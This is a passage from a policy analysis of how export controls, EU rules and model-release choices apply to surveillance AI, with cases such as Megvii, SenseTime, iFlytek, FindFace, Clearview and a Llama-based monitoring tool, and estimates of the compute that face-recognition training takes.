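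The decision required a licence for every item covered by US export rules, from chips to office software. The bureau would refuse applications by default, with narrow exceptions for items such as medical products that protect against chemical agents. Shipments already on their way could continue.

By the time of the listing, the surveillance system in Xinjiang was several years old. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation based partly on leaked emails, Kang (2025) found that the software company Landasoft had signed contracts with Xinjiang police in autumn 2015. The mass detentions began in late 2016. In a single week of 2017, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials detained most of them. The listing came more than two years after that week, and more than three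 years after police in Kashgar had publicly posted their notice for iFlytek's voiceprint machines.

Landasoft was not among the eight companies, although Kang reports that its software powered the platform. Human Rights Watch had traced the platform to a state-owned military contractor, but both findings can be right, since large contractors often build on other companies' software. Landasoft had earlier sold i2, an IBM program for analysing police data, to Chinese police, and leaked emails and records show that it copied i2 to make its own product. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of a sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police.

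### What the listing changed

Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The listing partly achieved that limited aim. Kang found that American sales slowed considerably from 2019, and that Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies until sanctions stopped them.

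But in 2022 Dell and its then subsidiary VMware were still selling cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, or to organisations that supply those police with data. Procurement records show that Intel and Nvidia chips remain critical to Chinese police systems. Contracts to maintain older American equipment, often through third parties, are also common. Dell says it complies with export controls, and Nvidia says it does not work with police in China. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist, told Kang that such sales raised concerns about possible violations but that he would need more facts.

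The companies on the list had a difficult few months. The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’* reported that they had stockpiled some components in advance, that the listing had affected Megvii's share offering and that American firms had become nervous about working with Chinese AI start-ups. But in 2020 Megvii and SenseTime had no prolonged difficulty raising money or winning foreign contracts, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics unicorns Megvii and SenseTime’s revenues reportedly bounced back*, which cites the Financial Times.

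The listing may have helped by pushing companies to look for other customers. Surveillance accounted for 53.8% of AI applications in China in 2019, according to a research firm quoted by the South China Morning Post. An investor in Megvii told the newspaper that the industry had already begun to worry about this dependence, and that the conflict with the United States was "a catalyst". SenseTime has since moved into generative AI, but so have many companies that were never listed.

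iFlytek provides the best information about the cost of losing American chips. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that using Chinese chips could add three months to the development of an AI model, as Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*, reported. Training on Huawei's Ascend 910B chip had reached 73% of the efficiency of an Nvidia A800, up from 25% at the end of the previous year. If so, a training run needed about 1.4 times as much chip time as on the Nvidia product, instead of four times as much. In April 2025 the company announced that a reasoning model trained entirely on Huawei's hardware had matched OpenAI's o1, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025).

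Liu has an interest in making Chinese chips look good, and he was talking about language models. iFlytek's voiceprint software needs much less computing power, so a shortage of advanced chips would have affected it less. Even if his claim is accurate, a three-month delay is too short to protect many people from a police system that has been in use for years.

An earlier control might have achieved more. In 2009, Xinjiang's police and data systems already ran on products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft. Engineers who worked there told Kang that officials preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace the foreign software, because it performed better and fitted the existing systems. Valentin Weber, who studied how Chinese police used American technology, described China's own capability as "close to zero". These accounts are mainly about databases and servers, though, and Chinese companies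 could supply face recognition themselves.

### Sales that cross no border

A Chinese company that sells face recognition to Chinese police isn't exporting anything, so the United States can't require a licence for the sale. It can only require one for the foreign chips, servers and software used in the product. The same problem arises in Russia. When American companies sell to American agencies, there is no export at all.

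| Transfer | Where it took place | What a US rule on foreign customers could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek to Chinese police | Within China | American parts and software |
| NtechLab to Moscow's camera network | Within Russia | American parts and software |
| Clearview's searches and phone locations to US immigration agencies | Mostly within the United States | Nothing |
| MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M to Chinese companies | From the United States to China | Very little, because the datasets were public |
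| IBM's i2 to Chinese police, through resellers | From the United States to China | The sale itself |

The control would have applied directly to the main product only in the last row, and that product, i2, was never a consumer product. Even in that case, the US government would have had to act before Landasoft learned enough to make its own version.

The US has restricted sales of police equipment to China since the aftermath of the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. Sanctions specialists told Kang that the rule does not account for newer technologies or for general-purpose products that police can use. Meanwhile, the US Commercial Service, which is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, helped match American firms with Chinese police and security buyers for more than a decade, according to Biometric Update.

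### Subsidiaries, parents and rented computers

An Entity List restriction has traditionally applied only to the organisation it names. SenseTime benefited from this in 2020, when the Commerce Department changed the entry from the whole company to one of its subsidiaries, Beijing SenseTime. Axios' *Chinese tech firm sidesteps sanctions* (2021) reported that the company's lawyers took this to mean that only the Beijing subsidiary faced restrictions. SenseTime then told potential investors that the listing had caused no "material adverse impact" on the parent company's business.

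The subsidiary owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business. In July 2021 the copyright notice on the company's main website named Beijing SenseTime, but by August 20, the day SenseTime filed its prospectus, it had been changed to Shanghai SenseTime. Axios could not establish which parts of the business each subsidiary controlled.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this kind of gap with its affiliates rule, also known as the 50% rule. The rule automatically extends restrictions to any company in which organisations on the list hold a combined stake of at least 50% (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed company owns 30% of a start-up and another owns 25%, the rule covers the start-up.

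The rule is not in force as of December 2026. The bureau suspended it in November 2025, during trade negotiations with China, until November 9, 2026. Just before that date, it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China.

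Even if it were in force, the rule would not fully solve the SenseTime problem. It would cover companies that Beijing SenseTime owns, but not its parent or sister companies. The committee would have to add the parent and sister companies by name.

A company that can't buy advanced chips may also be able to rent them in another country. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't distinguish between a police supplier and a Chinese games company, although lawyers call it an end-use control.

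### The European test

Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which has applied since September 2021, requires exporters to tell the authorities about surveillance products that aren't on the EU's control list if they know a buyer intends to use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs their permission. They can also require permission without a report from the exporter if they suspect such a use.

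The article applies only to "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The guidelines that the Council of the European Union approved in October 2024 explain the main terms:

- "Specially designed" refers to the main purpose of the product's development, not its only possible use. Products for purely commercial applications, such as marketing or billing, fall outside.
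- Surveillance is "covert" when people can't objectively expect it. This can include data gathered openly in a public place if someone then uses the data for a purpose that the people concerned don't know about.
- An exporter is "aware" only with positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A theoretical risk is not enough, but exporters must investigate their customers and can't simply avoid finding out.

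Suppose a European company sells a beauty-filter kit to a Chinese app developer that also supplies the police. The kit finds faces, smooths skin and adds cat ears. Because its makers designed it for people taking selfies, it isn't a cyber-surveillance item. Article 5 would therefore not apply, even if the exporter knew that the developer planned to reuse the face-tracking code in a police product.

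Suppose the company sells a police bureau in Xinjiang a complete face-search system. The cameras alone are outside the definition, however high their resolution. Software that analyses stored video can fall within it, and so can a system that combines cameras with AI. The company might argue that it designed the system to find wanted criminals using visible cameras. The authorities could reply that people who notice a camera don't expect it to track them because of their religion. The guidelines don't settle which argument should win.

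The exporter's knowledge would be easier to establish. The guidelines list warning signs, such as a buyer connected to a government with a record of repression, or evidence that someone has misused a similar product. A company could hardly claim today to know nothing about the police in Xinjiang. That claim would have been more believable in 2015, and a company that sold only the recognition software, through an integrator, might still make it. Article 5 would probably catch a complete system sold directly to a notorious buyer, but it could easily miss parts sold separately.

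Article 5, often described as a use-based control, considers a product's use only if the product first passes a design test. Consumer products fail that test, so the rule doesn't apply when a consumer company supplies components that are later repurposed.

### Rules for police at home

Governments can also restrict surveillance directly, whoever built the technology. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Clearview built its gallery this way. The Act would stop the company from selling its service in the EU, but Clearview says it has no customers there. European data protection law is a more promising basis for action against a company that copies Europeans' photos and sells searches only in America, though the fines are hard to collect.

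The Act also bans live face recognition by police in public places, with three groups of exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

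Under these rules, police could not use live cameras to look for a peaceful protester like Nikolay Glukhin. They could still search recorded footage, which the Act permits under looser conditions. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a government inclined to abuse surveillance might well call a protest a matter of national security.

Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August of that year, violations have carried fines of up to 35 million euros or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and several countries missed the deadline for appointing theirs. The bans cover AI on the European market and don't stop a European company from exporting a system that European police could not legally use. Article 5 is the main safeguard for such exports.

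The United States has no equivalent federal law. Some states and cities limit face recognition by their own police, and some states regulate companies' use of biometric data, but these laws don't stop a federal agency such as ICE from buying Clearview searches or phone locations. Kang notes that President Trump rolled back a Biden administration executive order meant to protect civil rights from new surveillance technologies.

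### Should governments control the use?

Most uses of these technologies are harmless, which is a good reason to control uses. In the study by Beraja and colleagues, only 14% of Chinese face recognition firms had won a government contract. A rule about police customers would not affect most of the other firms, or the people who use their products to unlock phones. Even police searches have to be judged by their purpose. Clearview runs the same software for a child abuse case as for a search for a protester, so no technical test can allow one search and forbid the other.

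Use-based rules can also cover repression that needs little technology. The platform in Xinjiang seems to have flagged people by simple criteria, which a limit on the accuracy of face recognition would not have affected. A law against detaining people for their religion would have applied to every step, including the work officials did by hand.

The main weakness of such a law is that the government with the power to enforce it may be the one committing the abuse. China's police were carrying out government policy in Xinjiang, and Russia has barred enforcement of the ruling in Glukhin's favour. Foreign governments can impose export controls, but they have other interests. In 2025, a US committee approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing,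 according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Miller & Chevalier found no additions to the list in the first half of 2026.

Sellers also have to know who their customers are. The American company Cadence Design supplied chip-design software to Central South CAD Center, which was another name for the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, a university on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal exports, and its combined penalties came to $140 million. The US authorities said Cadence had reason to know who the customer was, so they could punish it under the rule, but the university had already received the software. Identifying the real customer is even harder when the seller deals with an integrator. The licences and usage policies of AI models depend on similar knowledge of who the customer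 is.

Some of the delay in 2019 was avoidable. The committee could legally act on a significant risk, and the Kashgar notice gave it a specific fact to act on in 2016. The US government could have listed iFlytek that year if it had been looking for such evidence and willing to accept the diplomatic consequences. But a control based on use can't apply until there is a use, or at least a sign of one. Megvii had offered Face++ to developers for about three years before it launched its products for cities, and a rule about police customers would not have covered any sales during that time. A rule about the technology itself could have applied earlier, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on some face recognition systems.

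## Would controls on what a technology can do have caught them?

Controls on what a technology can do could have caught FindFace at its launch and Ever's face recognition model before any state bought it. They would have missed WeChat and iFlytek's dictation apps, because none of these products was built to search for an unknown person. The United States proposed export controls on face recognition in 2024 but never adopted them, and the proposal depended more on a system's intended purpose than on what it could do.

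### The 2020 inquiry

In July 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether face recognition and other biometric surveillance products should need export licences. It had put the Xinjiang police and their suppliers on the Entity List nine months earlier. One option was to add the products to the Commerce Control List, which names products that need a licence for certain countries, whoever the buyer is. Another was to control particular uses and customers.

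In 11 of the 22 comments the bureau received, commenters preferred controls on uses and customers to new entries on the list. They argued that the products are widespread and have many uses, so it is hard to write an entry that covers abuse and little else. They also warned that a broad entry would stifle innovation and harm American technological leadership, and that any entry could soon be out of date. A rule about customers would let officials judge each product together with its buyer and purpose.

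Eleven out of 22 isn't a majority, and many of the objections came from exporters, who would have had to apply for the licences. Their point about ubiquity is still good, because Megvii's software was already on most of the Chinese-made Android phones that had face recognition. The argument about obsolescence is weaker. An entry with a fixed accuracy level does go out of date, but officials can revise the level, and an entry that names a function, such as identifying people in a crowd, doesn't need one.

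Some commenters on face recognition pointed out that carmakers were developing keyless entry and ignition that recognise authorised users, and that airports and criminal investigators had uses for the technology too. Others replied that some governments use it to follow people and link their actions to profiles containing blood types, fingerprints, iris scans and DNA. This closely resembles what Human Rights Watch found in Xinjiang.

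In a smaller change in October 2020, the bureau began weighing human rights when it reviewed exports of any product on the list, as it already did for crime-control products. This did not affect products that needed no licence.

### The 2024 proposal

On July 29, 2024, the bureau proposed both kinds of control together. The control on customers would have required exporters to get a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or in a few others under broader sanctions. The term covered any body with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to town police. It also covered contractors, data centres, prisons and re-education camps that do such work, but not fire or ambulance services. Officials would have reviewed each application and normally refused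 it if they saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses.

This would have fixed a weakness of the Entity List, because the rule would have covered all Chinese police from its first day, without a committee having to name them one by one. But the rule was narrower in another respect, because it applied only to products on the Commerce Control List, while the 2019 listing applied to everything under US export rules. Like the Entity List, it also could not restrict a Chinese company's sales to Chinese police.

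The proposal would have restricted what Americans do as well as what they ship, whereas few other controls cover skills. If the bureau had specially marked a police agency on the Entity List, an American engineer might have needed a licence to help that agency maintain a database, even without exporting any product.

The other part of the proposal would have added face recognition to the list itself. The bureau said the new entry covered systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". Exporting these to most countries apart from close allies would have required a licence, whoever the buyer was. Systems that check whether someone may use a device, start a car or enter a home or workplace would have been exempt.

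### Design purpose or capability?

Under the bureau's description, whether a system needs a licence depends on what its developers built it to do. If two systems were equally accurate, only the one built to scan crowds would need a licence. The proposal set no thresholds for accuracy, gallery size or camera distance.

Only the bureau's explanation limits the control to mass surveillance. The draft list entry named face recognition systems in general but excluded products for detection and authentication, as opposed to identification. That exclusion comes closer to a capability test, because it separates one-to-one checks from one-to-many searches. But the software entry covered only programs "specially designed" for matching. Under the general definition of that phrase in US export rules, software can be exempt if its makers developed it for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products.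 A company that built one recognition engine for both phones and city cameras might have argued that the engine was exempt.

The software entry also mentioned matching voices, but "for facial recognition", so it is unclear whether the entry added any control on speaker identification. US rules already treated voiceprint identification equipment as a crime-control product, but this did not prevent iFlytek's sales to police in Anhui because those sales took place within China.

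The bureau's reasoning weakens the case for a design test. It wrote that there is "no longer any effective difference" between systems that need the subject's permission and systems that work clandestinely. Its reasons were that cameras can be tiny and easy to hide, and that people's attempts to avoid recognition will probably become less effective. NIST's video tests support this view, since the best algorithm of 2024 did almost as well on people walking through a concourse as on people facing a camera at a boarding gate. If the bureau is right, the fact that a system was built for willing users is weak evidence of what else it can do.

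The exemption for unlocking is still defensible for some products. A finished door lock compares a visitor with perhaps a few hundred employees, and its owner has no easy way to load a million other faces. But a developer who can get embeddings out of a software kit needs only a few lines of code to compare one face with a whole gallery. The draft exempted software "solely" for authentication or detection, but did not specify whether a kit still qualifies if a customer could also use it for searching.

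### What happened to the proposal

Exporters asked for more time to comment on the proposal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) extended the deadline to October 15. The bureau had expected the rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications, a small burden for a rule about the police of so many countries. The proposal attracted 17 comments, and no final rule followed.

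The bureau appears to have withdrawn the proposal in 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarises the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda, listed a rule on crime-control items as due in July 2024, the month the proposal came out. In September 2025, the firm listed a rule with almost the same description as withdrawn. It no longer listed the rule in its July 2026 summary, although a companion proposal about foreign military and intelligence agencies is still pending. The summaries give no rule numbers, so the match is an inference from the dates and descriptions.

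The 2026 agenda includes a planned control on equipment for monitoring telecommunications networks, limited to systems "meeting specified parameters". That wording suggests the control would depend on what the equipment can do. But the department classes the rule as a long-term action, which means it doesn't expect to issue the rule within a year.

### How much computing power does face recognition take?

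Regulators of general-purpose models have often used training compute as a substitute for measuring capability. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties to assess and reduce those risks. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, without testing what the model can do.

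The compute needed to train a face recognition model is roughly

C = 3 × F × N × E

where F is the number of operations needed to turn one image into an embedding, N is the number of images and E is the number of times the training goes through them. The 3 is there because working out how to adjust the network takes about twice as much calculation as producing the embedding.

A common research recipe supplies realistic inputs. A ResNet with 100 layers needs about 24 billion operations per image. WebFace42M, a research dataset from 2021, contains about 42 million pictures of faces, and the developers of InsightFace, a popular open-source project, train on it for 20 passes. The result is

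C = 3 × (24 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^6) × 20 ≈ 6 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 1/165,000 of the EU threshold. A single data-centre chip that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second could finish the training in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP with the same network and number of passes, the developer would need about 7 trillion images, or about 850 for every person alive. The inputs to this estimate don't have to be exact, because a model that took a hundred times as much compute would still be far below the threshold.

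Counting the compute used for searches would not help either. Turning Clearview's 60 billion images into embeddings with this network would take about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. After that, comparing one face with the whole gallery would take roughly 6 × 10^13 operations, which the same chip could in theory do in under a second.

Language models take far more compute to train than face recognition models. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. By that estimate, even the language models found in surveillance cases fall below the EU threshold.

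| Model | Approximate training compute | How far below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition model in the example | 6 × 10^19 | 165,000 times |
| Small language model for a phone (1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens) | 6 × 10^21 | 1,700 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B (15 trillion tokens) | 7 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion parameters in use at a time, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times |

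The figure for DeepSeek-R1 covers the model it was built on, since the extra training took comparatively little compute. The EU could lower its threshold to include R1, but a threshold low enough for the face model would also cover a language model that took a hundred times as much compute to train and only suggests replies on a phone. Compute is a reasonable guide to the general ability of language models but a poor guide to face recognition, a narrow task that depends heavily on having enough photos sorted by person.

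### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the US government tried to control some AI models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly covered chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, the requirement applied to every destination. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's, and the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the requirement to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

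The requirement never took practical effect. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, which audits the government for the US Congress. Miller & Chevalier report that on May 13 the new administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody had enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster note that the rescission also removed the export category for model weights.

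The control would not have affected any of the documented surveillance cases. Llama's weights were public and it was trained with too little compute to be covered, and DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese models. ChatGPT's users in China did not receive its weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download it. By that logic, letting a foreign police officer use ChatGPT to edit a report does not count as exporting the model.

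The rule that replaced it in November 2026 applies to data centres that give companies based in China and other embargoed countries more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could in theory train the example face model in about 13 minutes, so a police supplier could stay well below the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This exemption also depends on what a system is used for, even though the rule is about what the technology can do. It fits the evidence that police have not taken over recommendation algorithms, but a social media company may train its recommender and its censorship classifiers on the same kind of chip.

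### What a real capability test would measure

A better capability trigger would test what a product can do to a person who hasn't agreed to be identified. For faces, NIST's tests already provide the method. A regulator could fix the gallery at one million people, adopt NIST's limit on false positives, and require a licence for any model that misses fewer than, say, 5% of the people in the gallery under those conditions. All three numbers are necessary. Without a limit on false positives, for example, a company could make its software look weak or strong by moving the match threshold.

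The voice test should use telephone recordings, since police often have these. If police want no more than ten false matches when they search a gallery of 70,000 voices, the number Anhui had collected by 2015, the software can wrongly match no more than one stranger in 7,000. Published equal error rates don't show how many callers the software would miss at that setting, so the regulator would have to measure this.

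A regulator could also measure how well a model links identities by repeating the experiment in which Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles. It could then limit the share of accounts a model may identify. However, older, simpler linking may do more harm. The police platform in Xinjiang joined records of people, phones, cars and electricity use, which any commercial database can do.

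These tests would catch very different numbers of harmless products.

| Ability | Consumer products that might also pass the test | Consumer products that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face among a million | Phone-unlocking kits, photo albums sorted by person, identity checks for banks | Face filters, beauty scores |
| Finding a voice among 70,000 | Voice log-in for banks, assistants that recognise members of a household | Dictation |
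| Linking accounts to names | Most capable chatbots with web search | Older translation and spelling software |
| Joining records about one person | Almost any database | Hardly any |

Face and voice search are specific enough for a capability threshold to work, and the threshold would exclude face filters and dictation. But it would still cover many companies that never sell to police, since only 14% of the Chinese face recognition firms studied by Beraja and colleagues had won a government contract. The share is probably higher among firms whose technology would meet the threshold.

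The burden would depend on what the control requires once triggered. Licensing each of the 300,000 developers using Face++ would have been impractical, given that the bureau expected fewer than 200 applications from its entire 2024 proposal. Registering the model once and reporting any customers who search large galleries would be much less burdensome.

The test would also cover more software as the technology improved. Error rates have fallen so far that a threshold set to capture only the leading police systems of 2015 would now include a great deal of ordinary software. Raising the threshold every year would prevent this, but it would also remove controls from older systems that were still just as useful to a secret police force.

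A regulator could limit the product rather than the model, for instance by exempting anything that can store at most 10,000 faces. The exemption would cover phones, family albums and most offices. It would work for sealed devices, but in software the limit may be a single number that the seller can change in a later update.

### Both kinds of control, case by case

The table at the end of this section applies two simplified rules to six cases. The use-based rule requires a licence for sales to police and security agencies, and for any other sale if the seller has evidence that the buyer intends repression. The capability-based rule requires a licence for any product that passes the face, voice or account-linking test, whoever buys it. Both rules depend on a government that has authority over the seller and is willing to use it, which was not the case in China or Russia.

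The capability rule clearly works better for FindFace, whose users harassed women within weeks of its launch, long before there was a police customer to regulate. It would also have applied to Ever's model while the company was still looking for buyers. The use-based rule works better for iFlytek, because police departments appear by name in its procurement records. Neither works well for WeChat or Llama, where the state didn't have to buy the product.

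The two rules could work together. A company whose technology passes a capability test could be required to report its customers, and the government could then allow or block each sale based on the customer's purpose. Megvii would have had to report its first city customers, without every app developer needing to apply for a licence. The rules would not have helped where the government approved of the purpose.

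| Case and moment | Use-based rule | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Megvii:** launch of Face++, 2012 | No. The customers were app developers. | Probably not. Face recognition was still too inaccurate for large galleries. |
| **Megvii:** first products for cities, 2015 | Yes, if the company knew that an integrator was buying for the police. | Perhaps. It depends on whether the threshold suited the technology of the time. |
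| **Megvii:** alleged role in Xinjiang, 2019 | Yes. The allegations would justify refusing further sales. | Yes, but it would add little, because police already had the software. |
| **Ever:** launch of the photo app, 2013 or 2015 | No. The customers were people storing pictures. | No. The app did not yet recognise faces. |
| **Ever:** US Air Force award, 2020 | Yes, if the rule includes the military, but controlling access to a building would probably get a licence. | Yes, and probably from 2018, when the company had a model ready for NIST's tests. |
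| **Ever:** documented abuse | Not applicable. Nobody has shown that a state used the model for repression. | Not applicable, for the same reason. |
| **FindFace:** public launch, 2016 | No. Members of the public were the users. | Yes. The app searched nearly a billion pictures of people who had not agreed to it. |
| **FindFace:** NtechLab's software in Moscow, confirmed in 2020 | Yes. The cameras served the police. | Yes. The maker would already have needed a licence for its search software. |
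| **FindFace:** Glukhin's arrest, 2019 | Yes, if NtechLab's software was involved, since the target was a peaceful protester. | No additional help. The same software finds protesters and wanted criminals. |
| **iFlytek:** launch of the dictation apps | No. The apps served ordinary phone users. | No. Turning speech into text does not identify the speaker. |
| **iFlytek:** first documented police sales, 2014 | Yes. Procurement records name the police as customers. | Probably. The products were for identifying voices, though their accuracy is unknown. |
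| **iFlytek:** voice collection in Xinjiang, by 2016 | Yes. A public notice gave the buyer's name and location. | Only in part. A machine that merely records voices would not pass the test. |
| **WeChat:** launch, 2011 | No. It was a chat app for the public. | No. Sending messages is not one of the tested abilities. |
| **WeChat:** first state sale | No. The company censors because the law requires it, so there is no sale to license. | No. Recognising banned content does not identify anyone. |
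| **WeChat:** analysis of foreign users' files, 2019–2020 | Only if the rule also covers a company's own use of data. | No. Comparing the hashes of files takes almost no special capability. |
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** release, July 2024 | No. Anyone could download it, so there was no buyer to check. | Uncertain. Nobody has published its result on such a test, and its training compute was below the EU threshold. |
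| **Llama 3.1 8B:** first state sale | No. A police force can use the model without buying it. | No. A licence requirement at this stage could not recall the copies. |
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** monitoring code, reported in February 2025 | Only against the tool's developers, if the authorities could identify them. | No. The developers already had the model. |

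## What does this imply for releasing general-purpose models?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can sometimes notice that people are using it for surveillance and cut them off. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights. But a police force that loses access to one model can usually download another, so the form of release often has more effect on whether outsiders learn about the surveillance than on whether it happens.

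### What a developer can see, refuse and revoke

Developers have four main options, and each leaves them with a different amount of control.

| Release | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Some downloads, but not what people do with the model | Only what it trained the model to decline, and users can train that out | The licence, but not the copies |
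| Hosted access | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Single requests or whole countries | Accounts, though users can open new ones |
| Hosted access with identity checks | The same, with a name for each customer | Particular customers as well | Access for a person or organisation, unless they return under another name |
| No release | Its own staff's use | All outside use | Nothing, because outsiders have no access |

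The monitoring tool built on Meta's Llama is a good test of these options. It was discovered because its makers also used ChatGPT, with one account for the sales pitch and another to debug the code. OpenAI banned the accounts, which ended their access to ChatGPT but did not disable the tool. OpenAI said that assessing the impact would require information from the operators of any open models involved. But the operator of a downloaded model is whoever runs it, in this case the suspects. If they had debugged their code with a second downloaded model, outsiders would probably never have heard of the tool.

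If Meta had offered Llama only through its own servers, it could have seen requests to find posts about demonstrations and closed the account that sent them. The tool's makers could then have switched to another model. The user who debugged the tool also worked on malware-analysis code that referred to Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so they already knew of alternatives.

Identity checks would have added another obstacle, but a determined agency can hide behind a contractor, as the Chinese military university did when it obtained Cadence's chip-design software under another name. Another drawback of checks is that dissidents would have to give a foreign company their real names. Keeping Llama private would have denied the makers only that model.

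### What happened when Google and Facebook held back face search

In March 2011, Google engineer Hartmut Neven said the company could already connect public photos on Facebook and Flickr with people's names. According to CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, he said such projects had often stalled because of concerns about how privacy advocates would react, and that an established company had to be "way more conservative than a little startup that has nothing to lose". Google disputed the article. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Not Planning To Release Mobile Face Recognition*, Google said that CNN had taken Neven out of context and that it had no plans to launch mobile face recognition.

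Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, confirmed at a conference on May 31 that "we actually built that technology and we withheld it," as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. Earlier that month he had called a database of faces "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some company would cross it, according to Newser's *Google* (2011).

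Facebook also had a tool that its engineers believed could identify anyone by their face, according to a New York Times report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At an internal meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Facebook's parent company Meta, called the ability to identify someone at a dinner party "hugely controversial". Facebook did not release the tool, but in 2014 it had published the method behind DeepFace, its face recognition system, and other developers could build on it.

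Start-ups released the kind of face search tools that large companies had withheld. FindFace opened to the public in 2016, and Clearview launched its app in 2017, according to Harvard University (2023). Kashmir Hill, the journalist who wrote the first major story about Clearview, told the university that the company had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". Hornyak cites Clearview's own count that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had begun using its app by early 2020. Allyn reports in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* that the public can use PimEyes, a face search site that two Polish hackers developed.

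FindFace appeared about five years after Schmidt's statement, and Clearview about six. This delay probably overstates what the restraint achieved, because the withheld system was not very good. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on photo if at least 13 pictures of them were online. Most faces on a street camera are not front-on, so police would have gained a tool that missed more than half of the people they were looking for. Counting from 2014, when software first came close to human accuracy on web photos, the delay was two to three years.

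Even this estimate assumes that Google or Facebook would otherwise have released face search as soon as it worked well, and that police would have used it. The delay was probably shorter in China, where Megvii was selling products to cities by 2015. Still, two or three years without a search engine for strangers' faces did some good for the women whom FindFace's users harassed, and for anyone American police might have misidentified.

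A language model developer could expect less from the same restraint. In 2011 few companies had both good face recognition and a huge collection of photos with names, and Clearview had to copy billions of pictures to catch up. But a police force can download a language model in an afternoon. Restraint can also end quickly. Large companies had kept chatbots in their laboratories for years, as Allyn points out, but released their own once OpenAI had made ChatGPT public.

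### Face recognition returns in Meta's glasses

Meta considered putting face recognition into its first Ray-Ban smart glasses in 2021 but decided against it for technical and ethical reasons. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta now hoped to add it as soon as that year (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, 2026). An internal memo from May 2025 had recommended launching during "a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns.

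In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the glasses' companion app already contained the code, although Meta had not switched it on. The app was on more than 50 million phones. The code could turn faces into biometric signatures and store unrecognised ones on the phone, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report and said it had made no final decision.

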